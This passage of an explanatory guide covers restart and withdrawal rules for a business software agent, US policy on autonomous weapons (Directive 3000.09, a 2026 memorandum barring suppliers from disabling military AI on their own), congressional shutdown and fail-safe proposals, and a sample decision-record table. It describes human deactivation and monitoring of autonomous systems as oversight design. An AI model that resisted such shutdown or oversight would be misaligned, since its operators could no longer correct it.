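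The company also needs a separate condition for restarting the agent. A claimed fix is not enough if nobody can reproduce the failure. If the cause is known, the company can test that the repaired agent handles it and then restart on a small scale. If the cause is unknown, it should restart only under restrictions that would make a repeat much less harmful.

### What US policy requires for autonomous weapons

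The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Most such weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces begin to use them. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this requirement in urgent cases.

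Developers must test the weapons in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. After any change, testers must check that it hasn't weakened critical safety features. The armed service that owns a weapon must also watch for changes in the weapon's design or surroundings that call for new tests. A substantial change to the algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected countermeasures requires a new senior review.

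The directive sets no maximum error rate. It requires developers to reduce unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this doesn't mean avoiding all risk by never firing. It leaves a senior official to oversee minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. The directive doesn't fix the amount of human control either. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and that an earlier government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term.

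The directive is more specific about shutdown, requiring operators to have clear procedures for deactivating the weapon's functions. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or get further instructions from an operator. But the directive doesn't specify how many mistaken attacks should lead to withdrawal.

Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or very large attacks don't need the senior review if their targets are objects rather than people. The exemption depends on the weapon's intended purpose, not on how many friendly aircraft are nearby. A system like Patriot could probably qualify even where friendly aircraft outnumber enemy aircraft by 4,000 to one, but it would still have to meet the testing rules.

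The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The update may have replaced the requirements described here, which date from January 2023. The memorandum also calls for standard test methods and for AI that people can monitor and correct.

Under one of the memorandum's provisions, no company may have the ability to disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This prevents a supplier from switching off a system in the middle of an operation. It also prevents a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault from switching the system off alone, so the military needs a quick way to receive and act on a supplier's warning. The Arms Control Association's *U.S.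 Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the dispute that came before the memorandum. The Pentagon had taken what the association calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against Anthropic after the company refused to drop safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

Members of Congress want firmer rules. The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate panel's proposals cover ways to terminate a system, fail-safes, monitoring data and records of targeting decisions. A bill published by Senator Coons's office (2026) would require that people be able to deactivate any system that behaves in unintended or illegal ways. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, proposed legislation would also require the Pentagon to report autonomous-weapon incidents to Congress.

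Senator Gallego's office published a letter asking the Pentagon how the updated directive would prevent autonomous systems from attacking American troops. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the directive should explicitly cover the software that chooses targets and directs weapons, as well as the drones and missiles that carry out the attack. Otherwise, reviewers could examine a drone thoroughly and miss the software that controls where it goes.

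### Keeping a record of the decision

A decision record lets someone who wasn't present check the reasoning and notice when an assumption no longer holds. The table gives possible entries for the software agent.

| Entry | What the company might write | Sign that it is out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Severe error | Any loss of live data that staff can't restore within a day | A different kind of serious harm occurs, such as a leak |
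| Alternative | Staff do the same tasks for $20 more each | The staff who knew how to do them have left |
| Harm per error | $20,000, based on 300 successful practice restores | A restore fails, or nobody has tried one for months |
| Exposure | 4,000 tasks a week for 40 small businesses | The number of tasks doubles, or a hospital signs up |
| Evidence | 3,000 clean trials, with the model version and test cases | The supplier updates the model, or staff change its instructions or tools |
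| Authority | No permission to delete data or reach the backups | Someone grants temporary access and forgets to remove it |
| Withdrawal rule | Suspend after two deletions in 50,000 tasks, or at once if a restore fails | The person with authority to stop the agent changes jobs |
| Objections | An engineer thinks the test cases are too simple | A real failure resembles the one the engineer described |

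Abbas and colleagues warn that a model update can silently change behaviour that a company has already validated. The company should therefore arrange for suppliers to announce updates, and run its own tests regularly in case they don't. The record should also have an expiry date. If nobody has renewed the decision by then, the agent goes back to its most restricted mode.
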